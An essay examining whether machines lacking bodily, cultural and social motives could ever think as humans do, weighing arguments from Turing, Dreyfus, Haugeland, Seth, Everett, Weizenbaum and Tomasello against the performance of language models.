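# Would machines that learn like humans want human experiences, and could they ever think as humans do?

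## The question and the argument behind it

The debate over whether machines can think is about as old as the digital computer. Most of it concerns ability, such as whether a computer could win at chess, hold a conversation or prove a theorem. A narrower dispute concerns motives. Much of what people think about each day comes from their needs for food, sleep, company and status. Some philosophers, psychologists and linguists argue that because a computer has no body or social life like ours, it would have no reason to want what people want, however well it learned, and so its thinking would always differ from theirs. Others reply that engineers could build such motives in, or that a machine trained on human writing might acquire them without anyone intending it.

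People often confuse two claims. The first is that a machine that learned the way humans learn would still have no reason to want human experiences. The second is that machines will never think as humans do. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. Most people would say that a monk who has lost all interest in food, sex and sport still thinks as a human does, though a defender of the second claim can answer that the monk grew up with those interests and had to work to lose them. An engineer might also build a robot that has fairly human wants, such as warm baths and gossip, but decides how to get them in an unhuman way, by searching through ten million possible plans.

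The claim about thinking is also broader, because it covers every machine that anyone will ever build, while the claim about wanting covers only one kind. Evidence that present systems want nothing would therefore support the claim about wanting but provide very little support for the claim about thinking.

### Four premises

To get from wanting to thinking, a person needs an argument along these lines, where a "motive" is any state that makes a system pursue some outcomes and avoid others:

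1. Bodily, cultural and social motives shape human thought throughout.
2. A machine lacks these motives, even if it learns as people do.
3. Neither the machine nor its makers will supply them.
4. Whatever lacks them does not think as humans do.

Therefore machines will never think as humans do.

The conclusion follows from the last three premises alone. If machines start without the motives and nobody ever supplies them, machines will always lack them, so by premise 4 they will never think as humans do. Premise 1 supports premise 4, but less strongly than it seems to. An accent affects every sentence a person speaks, yet someone with a different accent still speaks the same language. Similarly, motives could influence all human thought without being necessary for human-like thought.

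The claim about wanting matters most in premise 3. Suppose a machine could rewrite its own program. To give itself a taste for company, it would already have to want that taste, or want something the taste would help it get, and a machine with no human motives has no obvious motive to start from. This argument doesn't apply to the machine's makers, because someone curious could build a robot that feels hunger whether or not the robot wanted to feel it.

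### Turing on food, sex and strawberries

The British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing touched on most of this before artificial intelligence had a name. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report, he imagined replacing each part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels. More than sixty years later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought this a fairly precise description of the robots then used in dozens of laboratories. Turing remarked that even such a creature would have "no contact with food, sex, sport" and much else that interests people. He still called the approach probably the "sure" way of producing a thinking machine, so he evidently did not believe that lacking these experiences ruled out thought. His objection was that the approach seemed too slow and impractical.

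Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) returned to the point by considering critics' objections. He first replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties and tries to tell which is the machine. He guessed that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Among the objections he then discussed was the claim that no machine would ever do such things as be kind, fall in love, learn from experience, or enjoy strawberries and cream.

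On the strawberries he gave a double answer. A machine might perhaps be made to enjoy them, but "any attempt to make one do so would be idiotic". The inability mattered, he thought, because it contributes to other inabilities, such as the difficulty of a person and a machine having the kind of friendliness that two people can have. (His own comparison was with two white men, or two black men, which suggests that he took friendliness to rest partly on a shared background.)

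The first half of that answer is the most believable form of premise 3, at least as it concerns the makers, who could do it but would not bother. But this is a guess about what engineers find worth doing, and it can't justify "never", because one person with funding and unusual interests could prove it wrong. The second half points towards premise 4. If a machine that doesn't enjoy food is harder to befriend, and if friendships shape how people think, then a small difference in appetite could lead to a larger difference in thought. Turing gave one example of one difference leading to another, but did not try to work out how far the effect goes.

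He had a low opinion of the list as a whole. He wrote that people usually offered no support for it, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and good for one narrow purpose. Yet he granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this objection a very strong one. He replied that it need not worry us if a machine can play the game well. That is fair enough for his purpose, but it does not help much with premise 4, because a machine could give human answers and reach them in an inhuman way.

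In the same paper, Turing made an early proposal for a machine that learns as people do. He suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He recognized that the machine would need slightly different lessons from a child's. It might have no legs, so nobody could send it out to fill the coal scuttle, and at school the other children would make "excessive fun of it". He thought such gaps did not matter much, and cited Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing in infancy but still got an education because she and her teacher could communicate with each other. Her case is good evidence that a mind can do without sight and hearing, but poor evidence about motives, because she had hunger, a sense of touch and a family, all of which the machine lacks under premise 2.

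### What "experience" covers

"Enjoy strawberries and cream" is a useful phrase to pull apart, because at least three different things can count as having a human experience.

A system undergoes an event when something happens to it that affects what it does later. A robot with a grinder and a chemical sensor could undergo eating a strawberry in this sense. Turing used the word "experience" in roughly this way when he listed what goes into an adult mind, which was its state at birth, its education, and "other experience" that nobody would call education.

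Felt experience is what it is like to undergo something. When someone has a toothache, for example, an X-ray can show the decay but not the pain. In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. He dismissed merely signalling pleasure or grief as "an easy contrivance". Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person, and that people instead follow a polite convention that everyone thinks. He did not deny that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he doubted that anyone had to solve it before answering his question about the game.

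In the broadest sense, human experience means living a whole human life, including a childhood, years of depending on other people, growing old, and knowing about death. Here the strawberries are tied to a particular summer and to the grandmother who grew them and has since died. Engineers can't give a machine this kind of experience by adding a sensor.

The wanting claim changes with the sense. A machine might have an easily stated reason to seek out new events, for instance because its designers reward it for exploring. Why it would want the feeling of an event is much harder to say, and so is how anyone would check that it had got it. As for a whole life, the danger is that the thinking claim becomes true by definition. If thinking as humans do requires having lived as a human from birth, no machine qualifies, and nobody has learned anything about machines. (Researchers who build learning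 systems add a further use of the word, in which "experience" just means the data that a program learns from. A system can have a vast amount of that without any of the other three following.)

### Learning, wanting and being rewarded

A learning method is how a system turns what it encounters into knowledge. A toddler who sees two or three dogs and pulls the tail of one can afterwards recognise dogs she has never met. She learns from few examples, explores for herself, and seems to build some model of how dogs behave. "Human-like learning" means learning by a method that resembles hers. The definition leaves out the learner's motives because including them would make premise 2 false from the start.

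A commuter who walks faster because she wants to catch her train is acting on a motive. A drive is a motive that grows as some internal quantity moves away from its target, and hunger is the standard example. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, the economist and AI pioneer Simon (1967) described drives as rising with the hours of deprivation until they cross a threshold and interrupt whatever the person is doing. They rise faster when the body stores less of what it needs. Simon also noticed that the drive alone explains little of human eating. A gentleman dresses for dinner and uses a knife and fork to eat roast beef that he has bought legally and cooked, and one could just as well say that he wants to dine in his dinner jacket as that he wants to satisfy his hunger. This illustrates premise 1, because his bodily motive is already mixed with cultural ones.

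Reward, in machine learning, is the number that engineers train a system to increase, like the score in a video game when a program learns to play by trying moves and repeating those that raised it. Turing described the same principle for his child machine. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal makes them more likely. Neither definition assumes that the machine has feelings. He also thought that reward could only be part of teaching because it carries so little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before finding it. A system can have a reward without felt experience, and it may not have the reward as a motive either, since the score can shape its habits without becoming something it pursues.

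Motive and reasoning can apparently be separated in people too. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, describes a patient who cannot generate an inner sense of wanting anything. He struggles to decide what to have for lunch or which colour of pen to use to write the date in his calendar. The essay concludes that thinking can solve problems but cannot by itself make decisions. The case fits premise 1 well as evidence about people, though it is one patient, briefly described. It shows less about machines, since a chess program picks a move every time, using a numerical ranking in place of wanting.

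### How a language model learns

Much of the present dispute is about language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn rather differently from the toddler. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. In the first stage of training, developers run far more text through it than anyone could read in a lifetime. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the text reads "strawberries and cream" and the model gave "cream" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The program adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process an immense number of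 times. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers written out. They usually add a stage with a reward, in which the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

No step in this procedure gives a model hunger or loneliness. But the text comes from people who felt hungry and lonely and wrote about it, so a model has to capture something about those states to predict the next word. Language models therefore learn from humans, but in a way that isn't much like human learning, and they raise a doubt about premise 2 that Turing's child machine would not.

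### Who disputes which premise

The psychologist Bickhard argues in *An Integration of Motivation and Cognition* that motivation and representing the world are two aspects of one underlying process. This is about the strongest form of premise 1, and it also supports premise 4. Everett (2015) ties human reasoning to culture, emotion and social bonds in *A Cultural Context*, which defends premises 1, 2 and 4 but leaves premise 3 open. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer turned brain theorist, defends premise 2 because he thinks intelligence has no goals until designers add them.

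On the other side, Simon disputes premise 3. He treated the psychologist Ulric Neisser's 1963 objection, that computer programs lack emotions and mixed motives, as a list of parts to add. People who expect machines to acquire human motives from human data reject premise 2. Those who judge thinking by what it can do, as Turing's game does, reject premise 4, so they don't need to dispute the facts about motives. Minsky, in his 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't*, disputes the "never". He distinguishes what is impossible from what is merely hard to imagine, which depends on the person doing the imagining.

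The arguments for premises 2 and 4 work against each other. Hawkins says a learning machine would have no human motives because he thinks motives and intelligence are separate. If he is right, a machine might lack the motives and lose little of the intelligence, which makes premise 4 harder to believe. On Bickhard's view, wanting and thinking are one process. If so, a machine that came to think at all would also have acquired motives of some kind, and a defender of premise 2 would have to explain why none of them could be human ones.

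## The case that thinking needs a body with needs

Bickhard's claim that wanting and thinking are one process doesn't explain what wanting does for a thinker. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the American philosopher Dreyfus (1972) argued that people's needs, and the bodily skills they develop in meeting them, settle which facts matter in a situation before any reasoning starts. Nothing matters to a computer in advance, so it has to find the relevant facts by sorting through the irrelevant ones, and Dreyfus thought the sorting would never end.

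Dreyfus was attacking the programs of 1957 to 1967, which applied explicit rules to stored symbols. They were good at logic, which people had thought uniquely human, but bad at recognising patterns, which animals do all the time. He suspected there was a reason for this. If detached, logical thinking grows out of bodily thinking and relies on it throughout, engineers had been wrong to start with logic.

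### Betting on a horse

Dreyfus's best example, which he owed partly to the philosopher Charles Taylor, is betting on a horse race. He admitted that a machine given the racing form, with each horse's age, jockey, past results and competition, might predict races better than the average person who tries. The difficulty is with facts that aren't on the form, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent fight with the owner. Human bettors often don't know such facts either, but they can see the relevance when they come across them.

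The programmers could respond by giving the machine more knowledge, such as veterinary medicine and how people behave after fighting with their employers. The machine then has to find the right fact at the right time. The programmers might label every useful fact "horse-race betting" and have the machine retrieve whatever has that label. But suppose the jockey's mother died yesterday. The machine may well have stored the fact that people often do less than their best after a close relative dies, but nobody would have labelled it as a fact about racing, because it applies just as much to exams, surgery and driving a bus.

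The machine could search by topic instead and pull out everything about horses, men and this jockey. Taylor pointed out that this would include everything about centaurs. It would also include the news that the jockey's second cousin has become dogcatcher in another city. The machine would have to test each of these facts to see whether it could affect the race.

If the machine stores ten million facts, the larger of two figures Dreyfus mentions in discussing Minsky, it can easily check them one at a time. But the mother's death matters mainly in combination with the fact that this particular jockey takes such things badly, so the machine must also check combinations. Ten million facts make about 50 trillion pairs, which would take about a year and a half to check at a million pairs a second. Combinations of three facts would take about five million years. A faster computer would reduce the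 time, but each further fact in the combination would still multiply it by millions.

Shortcuts cause problems too. If the machine ignores whole classes of facts, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. It can't sample at random from everything that might matter, because that would require a list, and such lists exist only for closed systems like chess. It also can't simply use the context to narrow things down. A knife means something different in a kitchen, an operating theatre and a fight, so the machine needs a rule for telling which context it is in. That rule depends on a wider context, which the machine needs another rule to identify, and so on.

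The human bettor doesn't have this problem, according to Dreyfus and Taylor. He wants to win, so he reads the morning paper looking for trouble, and the obituary stands out. Taylor claims that the wanting and the noticing are a single step. Someone surrounded by thugs sees a bulge in a pocket as a threat, without first working out that it might be dangerous. The bettor also has a general sense of what it is like to strain to win and how the effort can fail, so he can recognise grief as a danger to the jockey's performance without having stored that as a fact.

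This gives premise 1 a precise meaning, since motives now do a job inside thinking that nothing else seems able to do. One awkward case is the patient from the Edge essay, who wanted nothing and struggled to choose a pen. He seems to have kept his ability to reason about his options. If wanting is what makes facts stand out, he should have had trouble seeing what his options were in the first place. (A defender could say that he was still relying on habits of attention from before he lost his wants, if he ever had them.)

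### Why not just give the machine a goal?

It seems a programmer could give a machine the bettor's desire to win. Dreyfus quotes the experimental psychologist N. S. Sutherland, who called hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain "parochial" because one can imagine a complex and intelligent system with none of them. On this view, the machine needs a goal, such as winning the bet, but doesn't need hunger or any other bodily drive.

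Something does have to determine which facts matter. The pattern-recognition researcher Satosi Watanabe, whom Dreyfus discusses at length, argued that any two objects have the same number of properties in common. Suppose we have a robin, a sparrow and a brick, and count membership in each possible group of them as a property. The robin and the sparrow share two properties, because they both belong to the group of just those two and to the group of all three. The robin and the brick share two for the same reason. To find the robin more like the sparrow, a thinker has to treat some properties as more important than others. Watanabe said that people do this with their values, while a machine has only objectives.

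Dreyfus agreed that there was a difference but thought Watanabe had failed to explain it, since a value could just be a vague objective. He offered two explanations. One is that a program consults its table of objectives at set intervals to measure its progress, while a person's concern is always present and shapes everything he sees. Dreyfus made the same complaint about Simon's simulated emotions, which interrupt a program's work on one problem so that it can turn to another. He thought real emotions guide the work as it goes along.

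His other explanation is that needs start out vague. A restless person often doesn't know what he needs until he finds something that satisfies him, and then it seems to be what he was missing all along. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he didn't need before he met her, and much else in his life takes on a new importance because of it. Dreyfus calls this "creative discovery", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Samuel Todes. A programmer can't write such a need into a table beforehand because it isn't definite yet.

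The complaint about intervals is mostly about how people wrote programs in the 1960s. A chess program can score every position it examines, so its goal affects each step. The point about vagueness is better, but Dreyfus's own account of how people acquire skills makes vagueness look less like a barrier. He imagines someone waving a hand at random. The hand happens to touch something, which satisfies a need to cope with things, and the person repeats the movement, following only the principle "Do that again." This is close to how reward works in Turing's child machine. Dreyfus could reply that the person has a real need and the machine only has a number, but that is a different objection from the need being too vague to program.

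Wanting to win a bet is very different from a bodily need like hunger, so the horse race supports the claim that a thinker needs some purpose, or at least some ranking of what matters, much better than the claim that a thinker needs a body.

### What the body is supposed to add

Dreyfus based his case for the body itself on perception and skill. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who believes the apple is wax, and like moisture if she believes it is fresh. If she reaches for water and gets milk by mistake, Dreyfus says, she tastes neither for a moment. She has to recognize the drink as milk before she can make sense of the details, such as whether it is sour. In both cases, what she expects of the whole object determines what its parts seem to be.

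Dreyfus thought that expectations like these belong to the body. To learn what silk feels like, a person has to learn to move her hand in a certain way. The movement she uses to scratch her back isn't an extension of the one she uses to scratch her ear, even though the two places may be close together, and she doesn't use geometry for either. Once she has learned with her hands what a rough surface is like, she can also recognise one with her feet or by looking. A computer would have to list the features it found by camera and those it found by touch, then compare the two lists.

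From this Dreyfus concluded that recognising patterns is a bodily skill on which all intelligent behaviour depends. He aimed his argument at digital computers and had no objection in principle to an artificial body made of sufficiently human-like parts. His main evidence was speech. The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger had reported that machines could distinguish between twenty and a hundred sound patterns, but that beyond this the patterns crowded together and the method failed. Dreyfus wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a machine that could take dictation from any speaker, and that further progress was unlikely.

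Phones now take dictation without having bodies in his sense, so at least one kind of pattern recognition that he thought needed a body doesn't need one. Dictation doesn't refute his remarks about handling objects. He repeated a rumour that by 1965 Minsky had built an elaborate robot arm that nobody had yet programmed to move.

Another of Dreyfus's views makes it harder to use him in support of premise 4. He believed that cultures can change and even override instinctive needs, so there is no fixed human nature. With the rise of Christianity, for instance, people began to see heroism as a sign of pride and found goodness in the sacrifices of saints. If people kept thinking as humans do through such deep changes, human thought can't depend on any one set of needs. It might still depend on having needs that can change in this way, but that is a weaker requirement, and it is less obvious that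 only a human body could meet it.

### Haugeland and the pet rat

The philosopher John Haugeland moved the argument from perception to reading. In a 1979 essay on understanding natural language, he complained that computers "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, goes through his examples.

Some texts require only common sense to understand. "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" could grammatically mean that the bathtub was wet, but a reader rejects this because she knows what people do with wet coats. Other texts require her to keep track of a situation. In one story, a man called Khoja sees the moon in a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, then comes loose, and he falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. The story is funny only to someone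 who remembers what Khoja believes and knows what really happened.

Haugeland thought that understanding some stories takes more than this. A friend of his had a pet rat that used to follow her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that she might have crushed it by moving. She sheepishly let down her jeans and took it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some of which suggest being simple or stupid and others being bashful. Haugeland argued that to choose well among them, a translator has to see that the woman was embarrassed. He thought embarrassment could be understood only by someone who has a sense of self that they care about and that an awkward moment can damage.

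Haugeland's version of a fable by Aesop shows more clearly why a reader might need to care how things turn out. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake then bites all his animals. The farmer brings the snake sweets and proposes that they forget what happened, since they are now even. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and it will never forget its tail. A reader who only counted the injuries might find the farmer's offer sensible. To see why it fails, she has to understand that inflicting a loss can't always make up for suffering one, and Haugeland thought she could understand this only if she could lose something herself.

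This is a persuasive account of how people come to understand such stories, but it is less clear that theirs is the only way. Haugeland's own test of understanding makes his position harder to defend. Under that test, a candidate understands a text if it can use the text to answer the questions that competent people could answer from it. Only the answers count, so if something that cares about nothing could explain the snake's refusal and pick the German word for bashful, Haugeland would have to give up either the test or the claim about caring.

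### What language models do to the argument

Language models have put his defenders in roughly this position. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, concedes that current models appear to meet all of Haugeland's conditions except caring. When asked about the raincoat, ChatGPT replied that the coat must be the wet thing, since a wet bathtub is no reason to leave a coat in it. Researchers had also built the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses ambiguous pronouns to test whether machines have common sense. Several of the people who ran it, including the long-standing critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, now accept that language models have beaten it.

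Lemelin still sides with Haugeland. He draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that things make sense to a person only because she is concerned with her own life, including her past and what she might become. Engineers therefore couldn't build a system that understands first and add caring later. Lemelin gives the example of a biologist studying cell division, who attends closely to what she sees and to the standards of her field because getting it right matters to who she is. A language model has no such stake in anything, so on this view it isn't reading at all, however good its answers are.

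No answer that a model gives could count against Lemelin's view, because it is a claim about what deserves to be called understanding. Haugeland's examples, by contrast, were supposed to show that a machine without cares would make mistakes, such as choosing the wrong German word. One could try to turn Lemelin's view back into a prediction, for instance that a system with no stake in being right will be worse at noticing and correcting its own errors. Lemelin doesn't do this, and remarks that both models and people make things up.

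Dreyfus has a bigger problem because he made predictions. He judged further significant progress in artificial intelligence "extremely unlikely", and thought it reasonable to suppose that digital storage would never cope with what people know about the world. He argued that a machine would have to either search through an endless list of facts or leave some of them out. A language model does neither. It has no list of labelled facts to search. Training adjusts its numbers so that words about a death in the family raise the probability of words about a poor performance. When the text it receives includes both the obituary and the racing form, a mechanism called attention calculates how much each word should affect the processing of the others. For a given model and length of text, this takes about the same amount of arithmetic regardless of how many facts the training data contained.

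So the prediction that a system without needs would be overwhelmed by irrelevant facts has proved wrong, at least for problems that people can put into words. The difficulty Dreyfus attributed to digital computers in general came from a particular way of programming them.

Dreyfus has a good reply, drawn from his discussion of EPAM, a program by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum that classified objects by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. How well it worked depended heavily on the order of the questions. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmer had chosen that order using his own sense of what mattered, which nobody had stated. The same argument applies to language models on a far larger scale. Because people who write about racing care about who wins, they mention the jockey's grief and leave out his cousin the dogcatcher. A model trained on their writing picks up those choices.

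I think this reply is correct, but it defends less of the argument than it seems to. A hiker who isn't thirsty can follow a path that thirsty animals have worn to a river. Similarly, human needs may have shaped everything a model learned from (premise 1), but the model may be able to use that material without having needs of its own. That counts against premise 4 if thinking as humans do means being able to pick out what people find relevant.

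Learning from human writing has limits, though. Some of what people know is so familiar that they rarely write it down, as Dreyfus noted, drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Much of what people know about silk from touching it is probably like this. People also sometimes change their minds about what is relevant. Dreyfus took from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn the idea that in a scientific revolution the facts themselves change, so nobody can settle the matter by looking through the old ones. A more modest version of Dreyfus's argument, which puzzles about raincoats don't test, would be that a machine without needs can reuse the human sense of what matters but can't develop a new one.

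### Seth on living brains

The British neuroscientist Anil Seth's case for the importance of the body doesn't depend on machines failing at anything. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the English-language winner of the 2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition, he accepts that AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways and will become more so. He regards intelligence as mainly a matter of doing things and consciousness as mainly a matter of being something. He argues that consciousness, which covers what section one called felt experience, is more likely to be a property of life than of computation.

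Seth mainly disputes the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. A computer's software is separate from its hardware, so the same program can run on many machines. He argues that a brain can't be divided this way. Even a single neuron constantly repairs itself and renews its materials, and this activity is intertwined with its signalling. For instance, the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism.

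Seth uses this finding against a thought experiment, usually associated with the philosopher David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to signals in exactly the same way. The person would behave as before, and it is hard to say when her experience would disappear, so silicon seems able to support experience too. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has used this argument to claim that conscious AI already exists. Seth answers that even the first replacement is impossible, because a part that fired exactly as the waste-clearing neuron does would need a metabolism, and silicon isn't suited to having one.

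Dreyfus's bettor has needs as a whole person. In Seth's view, each of the bettor's brain cells also has needs, because it must keep itself going, while nothing in a computer chip works to keep the chip in existence. If feelings depend on that kind of self-maintenance, a machine could learn exactly as a child does and still have no felt experience of strawberries, whatever it said about them.

A defender of Chalmers can reply that the replacement part doesn't need to produce any waste. It could keep a running estimate of how much waste the neuron would have produced and fire whenever the estimate got too high, so the surrounding neurons would receive the same signals as before. Seth could say that such a part only records a need without having one. That may well matter to whether the part feels anything, but it is much harder to see why it would matter to picking a horse.

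## The case that thinking needs a human upbringing and social ties

Even a robot with a metabolism would have no relatives, which the linguist Everett counted among the differences between computers and people. There is no computer, he wrote, "with cousins and opinions about them". He thinks people learn to reason inside a culture, which he defines as a system of values, knowledge and social roles. People rank these values and can violate one while still holding it.

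Suppose a dinner guest hates the soup. She values honesty, but she values courtesy to a host more, so she calls it delicious. If her role were different, and she were the cook's teacher at a catering college, she would put honesty first. She doesn't have to work this out at the table because she learned it as a child from people whose approval she wanted, and she would be embarrassed to get it wrong. Everett credits this kind of learning to emotions, bodily sensations and strong social ties, together with a talent for something like statistical inference. People never put much of this knowledge into words, and he calls it the "dark matter of the mind".

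He compared computer problem-solving to the flight of an Airbus and human thought to the flight of an eagle, and he thought the two were alike only in defying gravity for a while. But an Airbus does fly, so the comparison fits premise 4 better than it fits his further claim that artificial intelligence isn't real intelligence. He also wrote that no computer could learn a human language. Language models have made that hard to defend as a claim about performance. His defenders would have to rely on an argument he took from the philosopher John Searle, that a computer running a program to translate English into Mandarin speaks neither language.

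Everett allowed that engineers might one day recreate emotions and social roles. A 2018 talk in Church Life Journal goes further, arguing that robots will always think differently from humans in important ways because they belong to no biological family, and things that differ biologically think about themselves differently. A robot did not inherit dark eyes from a grandmother, for example, and it was never a small child looking forward to being big like its father.

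This is right about some thoughts, but a foundling who knows nothing of her parents can't compare her eyes with her grandmother's either, and she still thinks as a human does. Like other people, she was once small and somebody brought her up, so upbringing seems to matter more to the argument than ancestry.

### Weizenbaum on human problems

Joseph Weizenbaum was the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that the problems an intelligence has to face determine what kind of intelligence it is. A person has to grow up, win other people's trust, and come to terms with the deaths of her parents and eventually her own, and no machine faces these problems. In a passage that Today in Science History reprints, Weizenbaum wrote that however intelligent computers became, their intelligence would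 always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns".

Joseph Weizenbaum thought people and computers did not belong to the same genus. The physicist Peter Putnam (1978), in *Re: Computer Power and Human Reason*, found Weizenbaum's arguments compelling but asked how such a difference could be possible, given that a general-purpose computer can imitate any other computer. One answer is that this generality concerns the rules a computer can follow, and doesn't give it human experiences such as losing a parent.

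It is less clear that a thinker needs to have the real problem. If the army mistakenly tells a woman that her brother has been killed, she grieves just as she would if he were dead, because she loves him and believes he is dead. A machine might therefore face a human problem without living a human life, provided it believed something was true and cared about it. Weizenbaum could answer that nobody comes to love a brother without having had one, or something like one. That may be true of people, but it would take separate evidence to show that attachments can't form in any other way.

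Weizenbaum conceded that a computer could be "socialized" in an extremely limited sense, and he asked how this must differ from human socialization. According to the preface of *Human-like Computers*, he thought the answer too obvious to give. But it isn't obvious which parts of a human upbringing affect thinking and which are just common to everyone.

### Tomasello on doing things together

The American psychologist Michael Tomasello gives a much more specific answer, based on comparing children with apes. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he describes an agent as an organism that pursues goals, decides how to pursue them in its current situation, and monitors whether its behaviour is working. He finds four kinds of agency among the ancestors of humans. Early vertebrates could pursue goals. Early mammals could also change how they pursued them. According to a summary of his view in Econlib's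 *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, early apes could predict what other animals would do from their own inclinations. Humans could also pursue goals together.

A chess program pursues a goal and drops a plan that has stopped working, so machines may have some of the kinds of agency on this scale. They would most clearly lack the last kind, which depends on "shared intentionality", the capacity to form joint goals with others and to know that those goals are joint.

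In *Shared Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) says two people have a joint goal only if each has the goal that they act together and both know together that they share it. Each then has a role to coordinate with the other's. Two strangers walking to the same station have the same goal but not a joint one, so either can turn off without explaining. If they had agreed to walk together and one turned off without a word, the other would be entitled to complain.

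Children develop these skills gradually over about their first fourteen months, along with a motivation to share experiences with other people. By age three they treat a joint activity as binding. Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2026) review experiments on this in *Evolutionary foundations of social identity*. Three-year-olds who had committed to an activity with a partner resisted the temptation to abandon it better than those who had not. When they did leave, they were more likely to let the partner know first. They protested more when a partner deliberately stopped playing her part than when she didn't know how the game worked.

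Children next extend "we" from two people to a whole group, including members they have never met. In one experiment, researchers at Duke University told three-year-olds "We are Duke!" and invited them to set up a tea party. An adult chose a cup, saying either that Duke tea parties always used that kind or that she felt like using it that day. The children copied her more often when she presented the choice as the group's norm. In another study, three-year-olds protested more when a member of their own group broke one of its conventions than when an outsider did, so they apparently understood that the convention didn't apply to everyone.

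Li and colleagues explain both steps by what humans needed to survive. About two million years ago, they propose, early humans began to hunt or scavenge large animals that nobody could get alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but a stag feeds him better and takes two people, so he should go after the stag only if he can count on his partner. Individuals who were good at working together as a "we" ate better. By perhaps 130,000 years ago, groups had grown large enough to contain strangers and were competing with one another. People now needed their group's acceptance to survive, so they evolved a wish to be good members of it.

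Tomasello claims that many of the most powerful human mental abilities arose to handle cooperation. To coordinate with a partner, you have to think about what your partner thinks you are thinking. If two people see the same thing differently and need to settle the disagreement, they need the idea of how the thing is regardless of either view. On this account, the idea of objective truth began as a way of resolving disagreements, although it looks like the least social part of thinking.

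The comparison with apes gives the theory some support. *Trust and Cooperation* describes tests in which Tomasello's group found that chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children reasoned very similarly about space, objects and causes, but that the children differed dramatically from the apes in social reasoning and cooperation. Other researchers dispute that the gap is so clear, and claim to have found joint commitments and norms among great apes. *Human and nonhuman norms* claims that dogs have key elements of shared intentionality. Tomasello replies that if apes do all this, it is unclear why they have never created cultures like ours.

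That reply depends on shared intentionality being nearly enough by itself to produce human culture. But premise 4 requires it to be necessary for human-like thought, which the ape studies can't establish. They compare apes, which lack both shared intentionality and human-like thought (if Tomasello is right), with children, who have both. So they aren't evidence about a thinker that got its concept of objective truth another way, such as by learning from people who already had it.

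Tomasello does not seem to rule out machines that think as humans do. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that people trying to make artificial intelligence more human-like could benefit from studying how agency evolved. He points out that the ancestors of humans went through a series of distinct, increasingly complex control systems before humans formed shared agencies and coordinated them through language. A language model instead starts with language, without first having goals of its own or partners to pursue them with. This difference gives engineers who want a human-like machine something to work on, and it supports premise 2 much more than premise 3.

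### Babies who want an answer

In 2024 the neuroscientist Rhodri Cusack and colleagues proposed that human babies are helpless because it helps them learn. A baby can't do much, so she spends her first months finding patterns in sights and sounds, without yet acting on what she learns. This resembles the first stage of training a language model. If the proposal were right, the start of human learning would not require motives or company.

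Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, replied that babies act on what they learn from the beginning. Within weeks of birth they cry in ways that bring adults to them. Between two and five months they start making sounds specifically to get an adult to respond, and the responses help them develop speech sounds. Babies want to communicate and rarely set out to learn words, which would explain why so many first words belong to social routines, such as "bye-bye" and "uh-oh".

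In their reply, Zettersten and colleagues also test a prediction of Cusack's proposal. If a long period of passive learning is useful, babies who start moving early should be at a disadvantage later. But babies who walk earlier tend to talk earlier, which is the opposite of what the proposal suggests. This is only a correlation, and some babies may develop faster overall. The researchers conclude that the truly helpless learner is the neural network, which finds patterns in what it receives "without motivations".

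This evidence about babies supports premise 1 well, but it creates a problem for premise 2. If wanting a response from an adult is part of how babies learn, then a machine that copied their method closely would also have to want responses, or have something that served the same function. The definition of human-like learning in section one leaves out motives, including whatever makes a baby explore a face rather than a curtain.

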